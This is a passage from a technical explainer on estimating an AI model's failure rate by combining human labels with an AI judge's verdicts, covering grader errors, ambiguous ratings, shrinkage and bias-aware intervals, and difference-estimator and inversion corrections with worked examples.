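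When failures are rare, the grading errors that matter most are false alarms. If a model fails 2% of the time, graders who catch every failure but wrongly flag 3% of acceptable outputs will flag 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.94% of all outputs. The reported failure rate is then about two and a half times the true one, and most of the reported failures are false alarms. With 5,000 labels, the interval would run from about 4.3% to 5.5% and exclude the true rate. The same graders would report a 10% failure rate as 12.7%, a much smaller relative error. They are accurate enough for common failures but nearly useless for a failure rate of 0.1%, which they would report as 3.1%.

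If the evaluator knows the graders' error rates, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

θ = (h − FPR_H) / (TPR_H − FPR_H)

In the example, the corrected estimate is (0.0494 − 0.03) / 0.97 = 0.02, the true failure rate. The correction removes the bias but widens the interval. With 200 labels, the standard deviation of the estimate is 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for perfect labels.

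The evaluator usually has to estimate the graders' error rates too, for instance by having a panel of experts decide the correct label for some outputs. If the 3% comes from 300 acceptable outputs checked by the panel, its uncertainty alone contributes a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point, half the failure rate being measured. Grading more outputs does not reduce that contribution, so past some point the evaluator gains more from checking the graders than from having them grade more.

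If nobody has checked the graders' accuracy, one label per output isn't enough to determine the true failure rate. A flag rate of 4.94% could come from a model that fails 2% of the time and graders who catch every failure but wrongly flag 3% of good outputs. It could also come from a model that never fails and graders who wrongly flag 4.94% of outputs, or from a model that fails 4.94% of the time and graders who make no mistakes. Choi and colleagues conclude that the evaluator then needs further assumptions, repeated labels or expert adjudication.

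Repeated labels help if people make their mistakes independently. Suppose two such graders label every output. They flag the same 2.1% of outputs, which is close to the true rate, and disagree on another 5.7%, so the evaluator can see that something is wrong. But if both follow the same badly written instructions, they will flag the same acceptable outputs, agree perfectly, and still report a failure rate of 4.94%.

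Human errors can also make the judge look worse than it is. The judge in the example catches 85% of true failures. If an evaluator compared it with these graders on the model that fails 2% of the time, it would appear to catch only 39% of failures, because most of the outputs the graders flag are acceptable and the judge correctly passes most of those.

Choi and colleagues also give a correction for this, but it needs an assumption that the correction of the human-only rate does not. The judge's verdict and the human label must be independent given the true label, which means that among outputs with the same true label, the judge is no more likely to err on those that people mislabel. This is doubtful if a confident tone or a misleading detail can fool both. Suppose the judge flags 12% of the outputs that people wrongly flag, instead of its usual 8%. The corrected TPR is then 91% instead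 of 85%, and the evaluator could easily miss the error because 91% is a plausible value. If the judge flags 30% of them, the corrected TPR is 118%, which is impossible, so the evaluator can tell that the assumption has failed. The experiments in that work use the benchmarks' answer keys as the human labels, so they don't test any of this on real graders.

### When more than one label is reasonable

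The discussion so far has assumed that each output has one correct label, even if people sometimes get it wrong. For qualities such as toxicity or helpfulness, there may be no single correct label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study outputs for which a single careful rater could defend more than one answer because context is missing or the standard is vague. Most labelling tasks make raters choose one answer. The paper compares this "forced choice" with a "response set", in which raters tick every answer they consider reasonable.

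Forcing raters to choose one answer loses information that adding more raters can't restore. Suppose 30% of raters call a reply a failure. It could be that 30% are sure it is a failure and 70% are sure it isn't, or that nobody is sure it is a failure, but 60% think either answer is reasonable and half of them choose "failure". Both cases produce the same forced choices, but 30% of raters would accept "failure" in the first case and 60% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, the response sets (the answers each rater finds reasonable) can be recovered only if the task tells raters what to do when several answers seem right.

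Arguable outputs can shift the estimated failure rate by as much as sampling error does. Suppose that, of the 200 outputs in the running example, 12 are clear failures, 172 are clearly acceptable and 16 are arguable. If raters split evenly on the arguable ones, the human-only estimate is 10%. Counting every arguable output as a failure gives 14%, and counting none gives 6%. That range is about as wide as the 95% interval, but unlike the interval, it will not shrink with more labels.

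Guerdan and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in data on toxic comments. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of raters would include "toxic" among the reasonable answers. If just 5% of the raters who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", the estimated share of toxic comments doubled. The 5% is an assumption, because the datasets recorded only people's forced choices. The researchers tried a range of values based on how language models answered when asked to pick one answer and when asked to pick every reasonable one. The result shows how fragile the estimate can be, but it doesn't show how raters actually choose when both answers seem reasonable.

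The same ambiguity affects the choice of a judge, because people and models may resolve it differently. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected by their agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets.

One can defend the forced-choice figure by defining θ as the probability that a randomly chosen rater would call a randomly chosen output a failure. The human-only estimate is unbiased for that quantity, and one label per output is the most efficient way to measure it. In the example, having two people grade each of 100 outputs, instead of one person grade each of 200, would raise the standard deviation from 2.1 to 2.8 points. But a team deciding whether to release a model may care more about a different quantity, the number of outputs that are failures on a strict reading.

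Guerdan and colleagues would leave the decision to whoever uses the results. A content moderator, for instance, may want to remove anything toxic on some reasonable reading. They therefore recommend first trying to settle the matter in the instructions, for example by adding a "maybe" option with a rule for when to use it. Where that is impossible, they suggest collecting response sets, which may take raters more effort. An evaluator who already has forced-choice labels can collect both kinds for about 100 outputs, which recovered most of the benefit of response sets in their experiments on choosing a judge.

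## Choosing one estimate or averaging the two

An evaluator who has both kinds of label could report whichever estimate has the smaller MSE. The judge-only estimate has an MSE of bias² + q(1 − q)/N, and the human-only estimate has an MSE of θ(1 − θ)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of human labels that are as accurate as the judge:

n* = θ(1 − θ) / (bias² + judge variance)

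In the running example, the numerator is 0.09, the squared bias is 0.00325 and the judge's variance is 0.000013, so n* = 27.6. About 28 human labels give as accurate an estimate as 10,000 judge labels, so an evaluator who has 200 human labels should prefer them.

Nearly all of the denominator is squared bias, so extra verdicts add little. The judge's first 100 verdicts are worth about 20 human labels, and a million verdicts would be worth 28. Reducing the bias helps much more. In the table, the judge's TPR stays at 0.85 while its FPR varies.

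| Judge's bias | FPR | Judge-only RMSE | Break-even n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 0.30 points | 10,000 |
| 1 point | 2.8% | 1.05 points | 820 |
| 2 points | 3.9% | 2.03 points | 219 |
| 5.7 points | 8.0% | 5.71 points | 28 |

With 200 human labels, the judge's estimate is more accurate than the human-only estimate if the judge's bias is below about 2.1 points, roughly the standard error of the human-only estimate. Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, reach the same rule for a medical problem, where a small randomized trial gives an unbiased estimate of a drug's effect and a large set of patient records gives a precise but possibly biased one. The records are worth using only if their bias is smaller than the trial's standard error.

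The break-even number also depends on the model's failure rate. For a model that fails 30% of the time, the judge in the example has a bias of only 1.1 points, and its estimate is about as accurate as one from 1,500 human labels. For a model that fails 2% of the time, the judge's estimate is only as accurate as one from three or four human labels.

### The bias is about as hard to measure as the failure rate

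To use this rule, the evaluator has to know the judge's bias, which can be estimated only with human labels. The natural estimate is the average of A − H over the paired labels. Each difference is 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a missed failure and 0 otherwise, so its variance is the share of disagreements minus the squared bias, or 0.087 − 0.003 = 0.084. With 200 pairs, the standard error is √(0.084/200), or about 2.0 points. The same 200 human labels give an estimate of the failure rate that is almost as precise, with a standard error of 2.1 points.

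Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) make the point more generally in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*. If the two estimates are independent, the bias is at least as hard to estimate as the quantity of interest, because the variance of the difference between the estimates is the sum of their variances. Grading the same 200 outputs twice helps slightly, because some of the sampling error cancels.

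In a typical sample from the example, the 95% interval for the bias would run from 1.7 to 9.7 points. This includes values below the break-even bias of 2.1 points, so even here the evaluator could not be sure that the human-only estimate is better. More human labels would not generally settle the question, because they also make the human-only estimate more accurate, which lowers the break-even bias. With 800 labels, the standard error of the estimated bias and the break-even bias are both about one point.

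### Averaging the two rates

The evaluator could instead give the judge's rate a weight w and the human rate a weight 1 − w. The average has a bias of w times the judge's bias, and its MSE is

w² × (bias² + judge variance) + (1 − w)² × human variance

This is smallest when

w = human variance / (human variance + judge variance + bias²)

Oberst and colleagues give the same formula with an extra term for correlated estimates. In terms of n*, the best weight w is n*/(n + n*), and the resulting MSE is θ(1 − θ)/(n + n*). The judge therefore adds the equivalent of n* human labels to the n the evaluator already has. In the example, w is 27.6/227.6, or about 0.12, and the RMSE falls only from 2.12 to 1.99 points.

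Even this small gain requires the evaluator to know the size of the bias. (An evaluator who also knew its direction could subtract it.) In *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators*, Rasmusen (2021) calls this kind of estimator an oracle because its weight depends on the true value. Rasmusen's example pulls a sample mean towards zero, which lowers its variance but adds some bias. Here the evaluator pulls the human rate towards the judge's rate.

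In practice, the judge's unknown bias has to be estimated. Oberst and colleagues use the squared difference between the two estimates, so the weight depends on sampling error in the human estimate, and the judge has the most influence when both estimates are wrong in the same direction. Suppose the 200 human labels happen to give a failure rate of 14%, four points too high. That is close to the judge's 15.7%, so the judge gets most of the weight and the combined estimate is about 15%. If the labels instead give 6%, the judge appears badly biased and gets less than 5% of the weight, so it does little to correct the human estimate.

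The next table compares this method with the others in this section, for 200 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. It gives each method's RMSE in percentage points, assuming normal sampling errors with known variances.

| Method | Bias of 1 point | Bias of 2 points | Bias of 5.7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Judge-only | 1.05 | 2.03 | 5.71 |
| Average, size of bias known | 0.94 | 1.47 | 1.99 |
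| Average, bias estimated | 1.58 | 1.84 | 2.37 |
| Test for bias, then choose | 1.55 | 2.27 | 3.16 |
| Soft threshold | 1.07 | 1.79 | 3.29 |

When the judge's bias is estimated, the average is better than the human-only estimate only if the true bias is below about 3 points. At 5.7 points, the average is worse than the human-only estimate, and this is close to the worst bias for the method. A much larger bias would do less harm, because the judge's rate and the human rate would differ so much that the judge's rate would get almost no weight.

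Oberst and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. In one of them, both estimates were averages of 1,000 observations with a variance of 1, so each had a standard error of 1/√n. The average of the two beat the unbiased estimate up to a bias of about 2/√n. It did worst between 3/√n and 5/√n, as did all but one of the rival methods. A bias in that range can do damage without being detected. In *No Free Lunch*, a study of estimates that combine human and model-generated labels, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that such methods look safe in theory because the theory assumes the bias stays fixed while n grows. Any fixed bias becomes obvious with enough data, but an evaluator with 200 labels can't count on detecting it.

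Oberst and colleagues prove that, for independent estimates with known variances, the MSE of their average never exceeds 2.25 times that of the unbiased estimate, however biased the other estimate is. In the running example, the worst case is about 1.25 times.

### Testing for bias first

Many researchers would rather test the judge and use it only if it passes. In *Elastic Integrative Analysis of Randomized Trial and Real-World Data*, Yang, Zeng and Wang (2020) build a medical version of this procedure, which uses patient records only if they pass a test.

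In the running example, a simple version compares the human rate with the judge's rate. If they differ by less than 1.96 standard errors, or 4.2 points, the evaluator treats the judge as unbiased and averages the two rates, weighting each by its precision, which gives the judge 97% of the weight. Otherwise, the evaluator reports the human rate alone. A judge with a bias of 5.7 points passes this test in about a quarter of samples, and those samples raise the RMSE to 3.16 points.

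When the judge's bias is 2 points, the rule does worse than either estimate alone. It uses the human estimate only when that estimate is far from the judge's, which often means the human estimate is inaccurate by chance. In the other samples, it gives a figure close to the judge's biased estimate.

*Adapting to Misspecification* (Armstrong, Kline and Sun, 2023) revisits a study of how newspapers affected voter turnout, which had a robust estimate and a more precise one that might be biased. At the worst level of bias, testing for bias and then choosing an estimate had a mean squared error 87% higher than that of the robust estimate.

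Armstrong and colleagues prefer a soft threshold, which avoids the sudden switch. The evaluator treats any difference between the two estimates as noise up to a set margin, and removes only the excess as bias. In the newspaper study, this method's MSE was at most 25% above that of the robust estimate, and about 40% below it when there was no bias. The comparison is less favourable for an AI judge. In the running example, the judge's rate has about one thirty-fourth of the human rate's variance, and their formula gives a margin of 2.8 points. The method then does very well when the bias is 1 point and badly when it is 5.7. They warn of this problem when one estimate is far more precise than the other, and suggest capping the worst-case MSE in advance.

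Chen and colleagues apply a similar threshold to ten drug trials, and in one case the larger source almost entirely determined the combined estimate. The CARMELINA trial, with 6,979 patients, found 0.37 percentage points more cardiovascular events with the drug, with a standard error of 0.78. Insurance records for 101,826 patients showed 0.56 points fewer. The combined estimate was 0.54 points fewer, close to the records' estimate because the trial was too imprecise to show whether the records were biased.

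None of these methods beats the human-only estimate at every level of bias. Oberst and colleagues note that, for a single quantity with normally distributed errors, no method can do so without further information about the bias.

### Why Stein's result does not help

James and Stein proved in 1961 that sample averages are not the best way to estimate three or more normal means at once. Akai explains that shrinking all the averages by a suitable amount gives a lower total squared error, whatever the true means are.

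The shrinkage factor that Rasmusen gives shows why the number of means matters. For k means, each sample average is multiplied by

1 − (k − 2)σ² / (sum of the squared averages)

where σ² is the variance of each average. Several averages together give a fairly reliable indication of how far the true means lie from zero, the target of the shrinkage. A single average does not, because one lucky draw can make a distant mean look close. With k = 1 the factor is greater than 1, so the formula would push the estimate away from the target.

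Research on combining biased and unbiased sources follows this division. *Improved estimation for multiple means with heterogeneous variances* (Green, Strawderman and colleagues, 2005) modifies an earlier method by Green and Strawderman that uses possibly biased information. The modified versions are for estimating more than two means at once.

An evaluator might have that many quantities to estimate. OpenAI's judge, for instance, graded responses in 19 categories of misbehaviour. Pulling all 19 human-only rates towards the judge's could reduce their total squared error. But as Oberst and colleagues point out, the guarantee covers only the total, and the error for any one quantity can still rise. If a team needs to know how often its model helps with weapons, better estimates of the other 18 rates are of little use.

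### Intervals need a limit on the bias

An evaluator minimizing MSE can accept some bias in exchange for lower variance, but a 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, whatever the bias. Testing for bias and then choosing an estimate can push coverage far below that level. In the newspaper study, coverage of a nominal 95% interval fell as low as 67%. In the running example, a judge with a bias of 2 points would usually pass the test. The evaluator would then report a narrow interval centered on a biased estimate, and coverage would be about 12%.

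To guarantee coverage while using the judge, the evaluator has to assume a limit B on the size of its bias. Armstrong, Kolesár and Kwon (2020), in *Bias-Aware Inference in Regularized Regression Models*, describe how to build such a limit into the interval:

estimate ± cv(B / standard error) × standard error

Here cv(m) is the 95th percentile of |Z|, where Z is a normal variable with mean m and standard deviation 1. With no bias it is the usual 1.96. When B is several standard errors, cv(m) is close to m + 1.645. *Bias-robust causal inference for panel data* (2026) explains why the resulting interval is shorter than one that adds B to the ordinary margin: a bias shifts the estimate's distribution without widening it, so a large bias puts nearly all the misses on one side, and the interval needs to allow for only one tail.

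If the evaluator can guarantee that the judge's bias is at most B = 2 points, the judge-only interval is about ±2.5 points, compared with ±4.2 for the human-only interval. The two intervals are equally wide when B is about 3.6 points. At B = 5.7, the judge-only interval is ±6.3 points, while a weighted average of the two estimates that gives the judge a weight of 0.12 has an interval of ±3.9 points.

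B is hard to set. *Confidence intervals for intentionally biased estimators* (2025) derives it from a limit on the MSE, since squared bias cannot exceed that limit minus the variance. An evaluator who knew that the judge's MSE was no higher than the human-only MSE could set B at 2.1 points, but the evaluator does not know this. B could also be derived from limits on the judge's TPR and FPR.

An evaluator cannot get a useful B from the data alone. Chen and colleagues prove that an evaluator can lower MSE without knowing the bias, but that an interval valid for a wide range of biases cannot in general be much shorter when the actual bias is small. These results apply to methods that use only the two rates. An evaluator can also use the judge's verdicts on the 200 outputs that people graded to estimate the judge's error and subtract it.

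The data can show that a proposed B is too low. In a typical sample from the example, a one-sided 95% lower limit on the bias is about 2.3 points, which contradicts any claim that the judge is within 2 points of the truth.

Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026), in *Introducing the b-value*, suggest reporting intervals for a range of possible limits on the bias, along with the bias at which the conclusion would change. Suppose a team will release a model only if its failure rate is below 14%. People find failures in 10% of 200 outputs, and a judge flags 12% of another 10,000. The human-only interval reaches 14.2%, so the team cannot conclude from it that the rate is below 14%. Weighting the two rates by their precision gives 12.0%, and if the judge has no bias, the interval extends only 0.6 points either way. The team can then conclude that the rate is below 14% as long as the bias is no more than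 about 1.6 points, or 0.73 human-only standard errors, which is the b-value. Lin and colleagues advise using a soft threshold instead of this simple weighting, because its interval stays bounded however large the bias is. With either method, the team must still decide whether a bias above the b-value is plausible for its judge.

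## Correcting the judge with paired labels

Averaging the human and judge failure rates, or testing whether they differ, uses only the two rates. If people find failures in 10% of 200 outputs and the judge flags 15.7% of 10,000 others, the gap could come from the judge's mistakes or from unusually few failures among the 200. Running the judge on the same 200 outputs largely resolves this ambiguity, because if the human labels are right, any disagreement is the judge's error.

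In the typical sample from the running example, the judge flags 17 of the 20 failures and 14 of the 180 acceptable outputs. Its flag rate on this batch is therefore 15.5%, 5.5 points above the human rate. With no extra human work, the evaluator now knows this gap and roughly how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. One correction subtracts the 5.5 points from the judge's flag rate. Another uses the two error rates to estimate the failure rate from the flag rate.

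### Subtracting the judge's average error

The difference estimator takes the judge's rate on the large sample and subtracts its average error on the paired labels:

θ̂_D = Ā_N − (Ā_n − H̄_n)

Ā_N is the share of the N judge-only outputs that the judge flags. Ā_n is the share of the n paired outputs that the judge flags, and H̄_n is the share of those same outputs that the human graders flag. If the judge flags 1,570 of the 10,000 judge-only outputs, the estimate is 15.7 − (15.5 − 10.0) = 10.2%.

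The judge's rate averages q on either sample, and the human rate averages θ, so the proof that the estimator is unbiased takes two lines:

E[θ̂_D] = E[Ā_N] − E[Ā_n] + E[H̄_n]

= q − q + θ = θ

The proof holds even if the judge is inaccurate, but it requires that both sets of outputs be random samples from the same population and that the paired labels play no part in designing the judge. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) states the second condition for any model whose predictions replace measurements. This condition is easy to break. Suppose an evaluator rewrites the judge's prompt until it wrongly flags only 5% of the acceptable outputs among the 200 with paired labels, while it still wrongly flags 8% of new ones. The measured error is then 3.0 points instead of 5.7, and the corrected estimate averages 12.7%.

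The two samples are independent, so their variances add:

Var(θ̂_D) = Var(A)/N + Var(A − H)/n

In the example, Var(A) is 0.132 and Var(A − H), the variance of the judge's error, is 0.084. The standard error is therefore √(0.132/10,000 + 0.084/200), about 2.08 points, compared with 2.12 for the human labels alone. Adding the 10,000 judge verdicts narrows the 95% interval only from ±4.2 points to ±4.1.

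The estimator is much older than AI judges. Survey statisticians use it when they have a rough figure for every member of a population and careful measurements for a few. Angelopoulos and colleagues gave the approach its machine-learning name, prediction-powered inference (PPI), and extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. They acknowledge that, for a simple average, their method is the survey researchers' difference estimator. They also say that its interval is narrower than the classical one when the predictions are good, and the judge in the example is only just good enough for this.

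### What the correction gains and what it costs

Rearranging the formula shows where the gain comes from:

θ̂_D = H̄_n + (Ā_N − Ā_n)

This is the human-only estimate plus an adjustment for the difference between the judge's flag rates on the 200 outputs and on the large sample. Suppose that by chance the 200 outputs contain 28 failures, so the human-only estimate is 14%. The judge flags 24 of those failures and 14 acceptable outputs, which is 19% of the 200. That is 3.3 percentage points above its rate on the large sample, so the adjustment lowers the estimate to 10.7%, much closer to the true rate.

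Now suppose the batch contains exactly 20 failures and the judge catches 17 of them, but it wrongly flags 20 acceptable outputs instead of 14. It therefore flags 18.5% of the batch, and the adjustment lowers a correct human-only estimate of 10% to 7.2%. The correction removes some of the error from chance variation in how many failures the sample contains, but adds error from chance variation in how many mistakes the judge makes on it. With the example's judge, the amounts removed and added are almost equal.

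When N is very large, the Var(A)/N term vanishes and the comparison with human labels alone is simple. The difference estimator has the lower variance when

Var(A − H) < Var(H)

Var(A) − 2Cov(A, H) + Var(H) < Var(H)

Var(A) < 2Cov(A, H)

For two yes-or-no labels, the covariance is θ(1 − θ)J, or 0.0693 in the example. Twice that is 0.1386, slightly more than the judge's variance of 0.1324, so the condition holds.

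The ratio Cov(A, H)/Var(A) equals the failure rate among flagged outputs minus the failure rate among passed ones, so the condition requires this gap to exceed 50 percentage points. In the example, 54.1% of flagged outputs and 1.8% of passed outputs are failures, a gap of 52.3 points. If the judge's FPR were 9% instead of 8%, the difference estimator would be less precise than an estimate that ignores the judge's labels.

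A judge that flagged 15.7% of outputs at random would leave the difference estimator unbiased but raise its standard error to about 3.4 points.

### Working back from the judge's error rates

The second correction starts from the formula for the judge's flag rate and solves it for θ:

q = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR = FPR + Jθ

θ = (q − FPR) / J

The evaluator substitutes the judge's rate on the large sample for q and estimates TPR and FPR from the paired labels. In the typical sample, the estimated TPR is 17/20, or 85%, and the estimated FPR is 14/180, or 7.8%. The corrected failure rate is (15.7 − 7.8) / (85 − 7.8), or about 10.3%.

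The same algebra corrects for human graders' mistakes when the evaluator knows their error rates. It comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have a disease, and gave the adjustment. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends the Rogan–Gladen estimator for AI judges. That paper estimates accuracy, so its "positive" is a correct answer. Its specificity is the TPR for failures, its sensitivity is 1 − FPR, and the failure rate is 1 minus the accuracy.

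All three quantities in the formula are estimates, and each adds uncertainty. With n₁ failures and n₀ acceptable outputs among the paired labels, the variance is approximately

Var(θ̂_I) ≈ (1/J²) × [q(1 − q)/N + (1 − θ)² FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + θ² TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁]

For n₁ = 20 and n₀ = 180, the terms in brackets are 0.000013, 0.000331 and 0.000064. Most of the uncertainty comes from the FPR, because acceptable outputs are so common that a small error in the FPR shifts the estimate a lot. Dividing the sum by J² = 0.593 gives a standard error of about 2.62 points and an interval of ±5.1 points. Inversion removes the judge's 5.7-point bias, but the standard error is about a quarter larger than that from the 200 human labels alone.

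The factor 1/J² makes inversion imprecise when the judge is weak. It multiplies the variance by 1.7 when J is 0.77, by 4 when J is 0.5 and by 25 when J is 0.2, and the formula is undefined when J is zero. In Fiedler's biology test, one judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, which puts the factor above 100. The resulting intervals for Gemma 3's accuracy covered most of the range from 0% to 100%.

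Inversion is also slightly biased, because it divides by an estimate. The bias is negligible in the running example, about 0.05 points according to an approximation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The bias grows as the number of paired labels falls or the judge gets weaker. With only 20 paired labels and a failure rate of 10%, about one in eight samples of that size would contain no failures, and the evaluator could not estimate the TPR. The difference estimator would still give an estimate, though an imprecise one.

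Both corrections can produce impossible values. With samples of 200 and a model that fails 2% of the time, inversion would give a negative failure rate in roughly a fifth of samples, and the difference estimator in roughly a sixth. Reporting zero instead makes the estimate too high on average.

### Why inversion is the noisier correction

The two methods are more closely related than their formulas suggest. On the paired outputs, the judge's rate equals the estimated FPR plus the estimated J times the human rate, exactly as q equals FPR + Jθ in the population. Substituting this into the inversion formula gives

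θ̂_I = H̄_n + (Ā_N − Ā_n) / Ĵ

So inversion makes the same adjustment as the difference estimator but divides it by the estimated J, which makes the adjustment about 1.3 times as large here. In the sample with 28 failures, inversion gives 9.7% and the difference estimator gives 10.7%, both close to the truth. In the sample with too many false alarms, inversion gives 6.2% instead of 7.2% because it enlarges an adjustment that was already a mistake.

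The break-even condition follows from this form. For a very large N, the variance of the inversion estimate, multiplied by n, is

Var(H) − 2Cov(A, H)/J + Var(A)/J²

Because Cov(A, H) = J × Var(H), this simplifies to Var(A)/J² − Var(H). It is smaller than Var(H) when

Var(A) < 2J² Var(H), or ρ² = J² Var(H)/Var(A) > 1/2

The judge in the example has ρ² = 0.40, so inversion does worse than human labels alone, no matter how many judge verdicts are added.

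Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the difference estimator's large-sample variance is never higher than that of inversion when J is positive, and that the two are equal only for a perfect judge. For a very large N, the reason fits in one line. Subtracting one variance from the other, again multiplied by n, gives

(1/J − 1) × [(1/J + 1) Var(A) − 2Cov(A, H)]

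Neither factor can be negative. The first cannot because J is at most 1. The second cannot because the ratio of the covariance to Var(A) is a difference between two probabilities, so the covariance cannot exceed Var(A). With a finite N, inversion does even worse because it also magnifies the sampling error in the judge's large sample. If even the unmagnified adjustment is often too large, an evaluator may do better by shrinking it.

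The table shows how both corrections depend on the judge's FPR, with the rest of the running example unchanged. The last three columns give RMSE in percentage points. The RMSE for human labels alone is always 2.12.

| Judge's FPR | ρ² | Judge-only | Difference estimator | Error-rate inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4% | 0.56 | 2.13 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 6% | 0.47 | 3.92 | 1.87 | 2.30 |
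| 8% | 0.40 | 5.71 | 2.08 | 2.62 |
| 15% | 0.26 | 12.0 | 2.64 | 3.66 |

With an FPR of 4%, both corrections beat the human labels. At 6% only the difference estimator does, and at 15% neither does.

If a judge's TPR and FPR are the same for every model, inversion lets an evaluator measure them once and reuse them, which the difference estimator does not allow. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* prefers inversion for this reason, despite its higher variance. This argument doesn't apply when the paired labels come from the model being evaluated, as in the example.

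### How good a judge has to be

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also shows when it is better to use a fixed number of human labels to correct a judge than to measure the rate directly. It assumes unlimited judge verdicts and uses inversion. For a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, it derives the range of true accuracies for which the corrected estimate has lower variance than the direct one. The range is symmetric around 50%, so it is the same for failure rates. The table gives some values for this range and for the corresponding range for the difference estimator, which follows from the condition Var(A) < 2Cov(A, H).

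| Judge's accuracy on both kinds of output | Inversion beats human labels | Difference estimator beats human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | never | failure rates of 17% to 83% |
| 90% | 17% to 83% | 10% to 90% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% | 5% to 95% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% | 1% to 99% |

Even at a failure rate of 50%, the most favourable case, inversion needs a judge that is right more than 85.4% of the time, and the difference estimator needs one that is right more than 75% of the time. Both need a more accurate judge as failures become rarer. The judge in the running example is less accurate on failures than on acceptable outputs, so the range of failure rates over which it is good enough is not centred on 50%. That range is about 17% to 74% for inversion and 9% to 85% for the difference estimator. A true failure rate of 10% is just inside the difference estimator's range.

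The paper then tests real judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The goal is to estimate how often one model, Alpaca-13B, wins, so each loss counts as a failure. None of the seven judges was accurate enough for inversion to beat human labels, although stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons with human preferences, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough when estimating GPT-4's win rate, so the same judge can be worth correcting on one task and not on another. Newer judges have since surpassed these and may be accurate enough on both tasks. But votes on Chatbot Arena are partly a matter of taste, which limits how well any judge can predict them.

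Chen and colleagues used data from the same website to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had between 414 and 494 votes. They treated a random 10% of the votes as the human labels and repeated this 1,000 times. The 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide with inversion, which is nearly the whole scale, and 35 to 44 points with the difference estimator.

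The human labels alone would have given a narrower interval than either. With 41 to 49 votes and a win rate near 50%, the standard formula gives a 90% interval 24 to 26 points wide. The correction did worse because the judges fell short of the break-even condition, Var(A) < 2Cov(A, H), which reduces to J > 0.5 when about half of the labels are positive. The highest J that Chen and colleagues measured was 0.46. These were hard comparisons between closely matched models, so the results are weak evidence about judges that check code or look for clear policy violations. They do show that an evaluator can apply a valid correction with a recent judge and get a wider interval than the human labels alone would have given.

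### When correcting makes the estimate worse

A corrected estimate can fail to beat human labels, and it can also have a higher MSE than the raw judge rate. Fiedler reports that Greiner (2003), in *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator*, showed that inversion can raise the MSE in studies of disease prevalence, first with a mathematical approximation and then with simulations.

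The difference estimator behaves in the same way, and its condition is easy to derive. The raw rate has an MSE of bias² + Var(A)/N, and the corrected rate has an MSE of Var(A − H)/n + Var(A)/N. Correcting therefore helps only if

bias² > Var(A − H)/n

The correction helps only if the judge's bias is larger than the standard error with which the evaluator can measure it. In the running example, the bias is 5.7 points and that standard error is 2.0, so the correction cuts the RMSE from 5.7 points to 2.1. If the same judge graded a model that fails 35% of the time, where its errors cancel, the correction would raise the RMSE from 0.5 points to 2.3. Both corrections also worsen the estimate from the judge with a 1% FPR in the earlier table, because its bias is only 0.6 points.

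Something similar happened when *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* ranked six older chatbots by their win rates on Chatbot Arena. The researchers split the data at random 100 times, each time using 10% of the human votes to correct the judge by inversion. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never put all six models in the right order, while the corrected ones did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw win rates gave the right order in 86% of splits and the corrected ones in 46%. GPT-4.1's ranking was already mostly correct, so the correction mainly added noise. When the researchers used 40% of the votes for the correction, the corrected ranking was right more often than the raw one, in 75% of splits compared with 61%.

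The correction can matter even when the judge seems good. The true bias could be a few points even if the measured bias is near zero, and the raw rate's interval ignores that possibility. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulated a judge that catches 70% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of right ones, with 200 paired labels and 1,000 judge-only verdicts. Intervals around the raw rate had coverage near zero at all but a few true accuracies, while intervals around the inverted rate had coverage close to 95% throughout. The latter intervals add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each estimated error rate to stabilize it.

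## Weighting the correction, and how many human labels a judge can save

The difference estimator adjusts the human-only estimate by the whole gap between the judge's flag rates on the two samples, and inversion adjusts it by even more. A smaller adjustment than either works better. The tuned estimator multiplies the gap by a weight λ:

θ̂_λ = H̄_n + λ(Ā_N − Ā_n)

Setting λ to 0 gives the human-only estimate, setting it to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 1/Ĵ gives inversion. Machine-learning researchers call the version with the best weight PPI++. Dorner and colleagues point out that Chaganty and colleagues had already used an essentially equivalent method in 2018 to correct automatic scores for machine-written text. With the automatic scores of that time, the method improved precision only as much as adding about 10% more human labels would have.

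Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because both flag rates average q, which makes the gap between them average zero. The weight affects only the variance, so the best weight is the one that minimizes it.

### The best weight

Because the two samples are independent, the variance is

Var(θ̂_λ) = Var(H)/n + λ² Var(A)(1/n + 1/N) − 2λ Cov(A, H)/n

The first term is the variance of the human-only estimate. The second is the noise that the adjustment adds, and the third is the noise it removes. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

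2λ Var(A)(1/n + 1/N) = 2 Cov(A, H)/n
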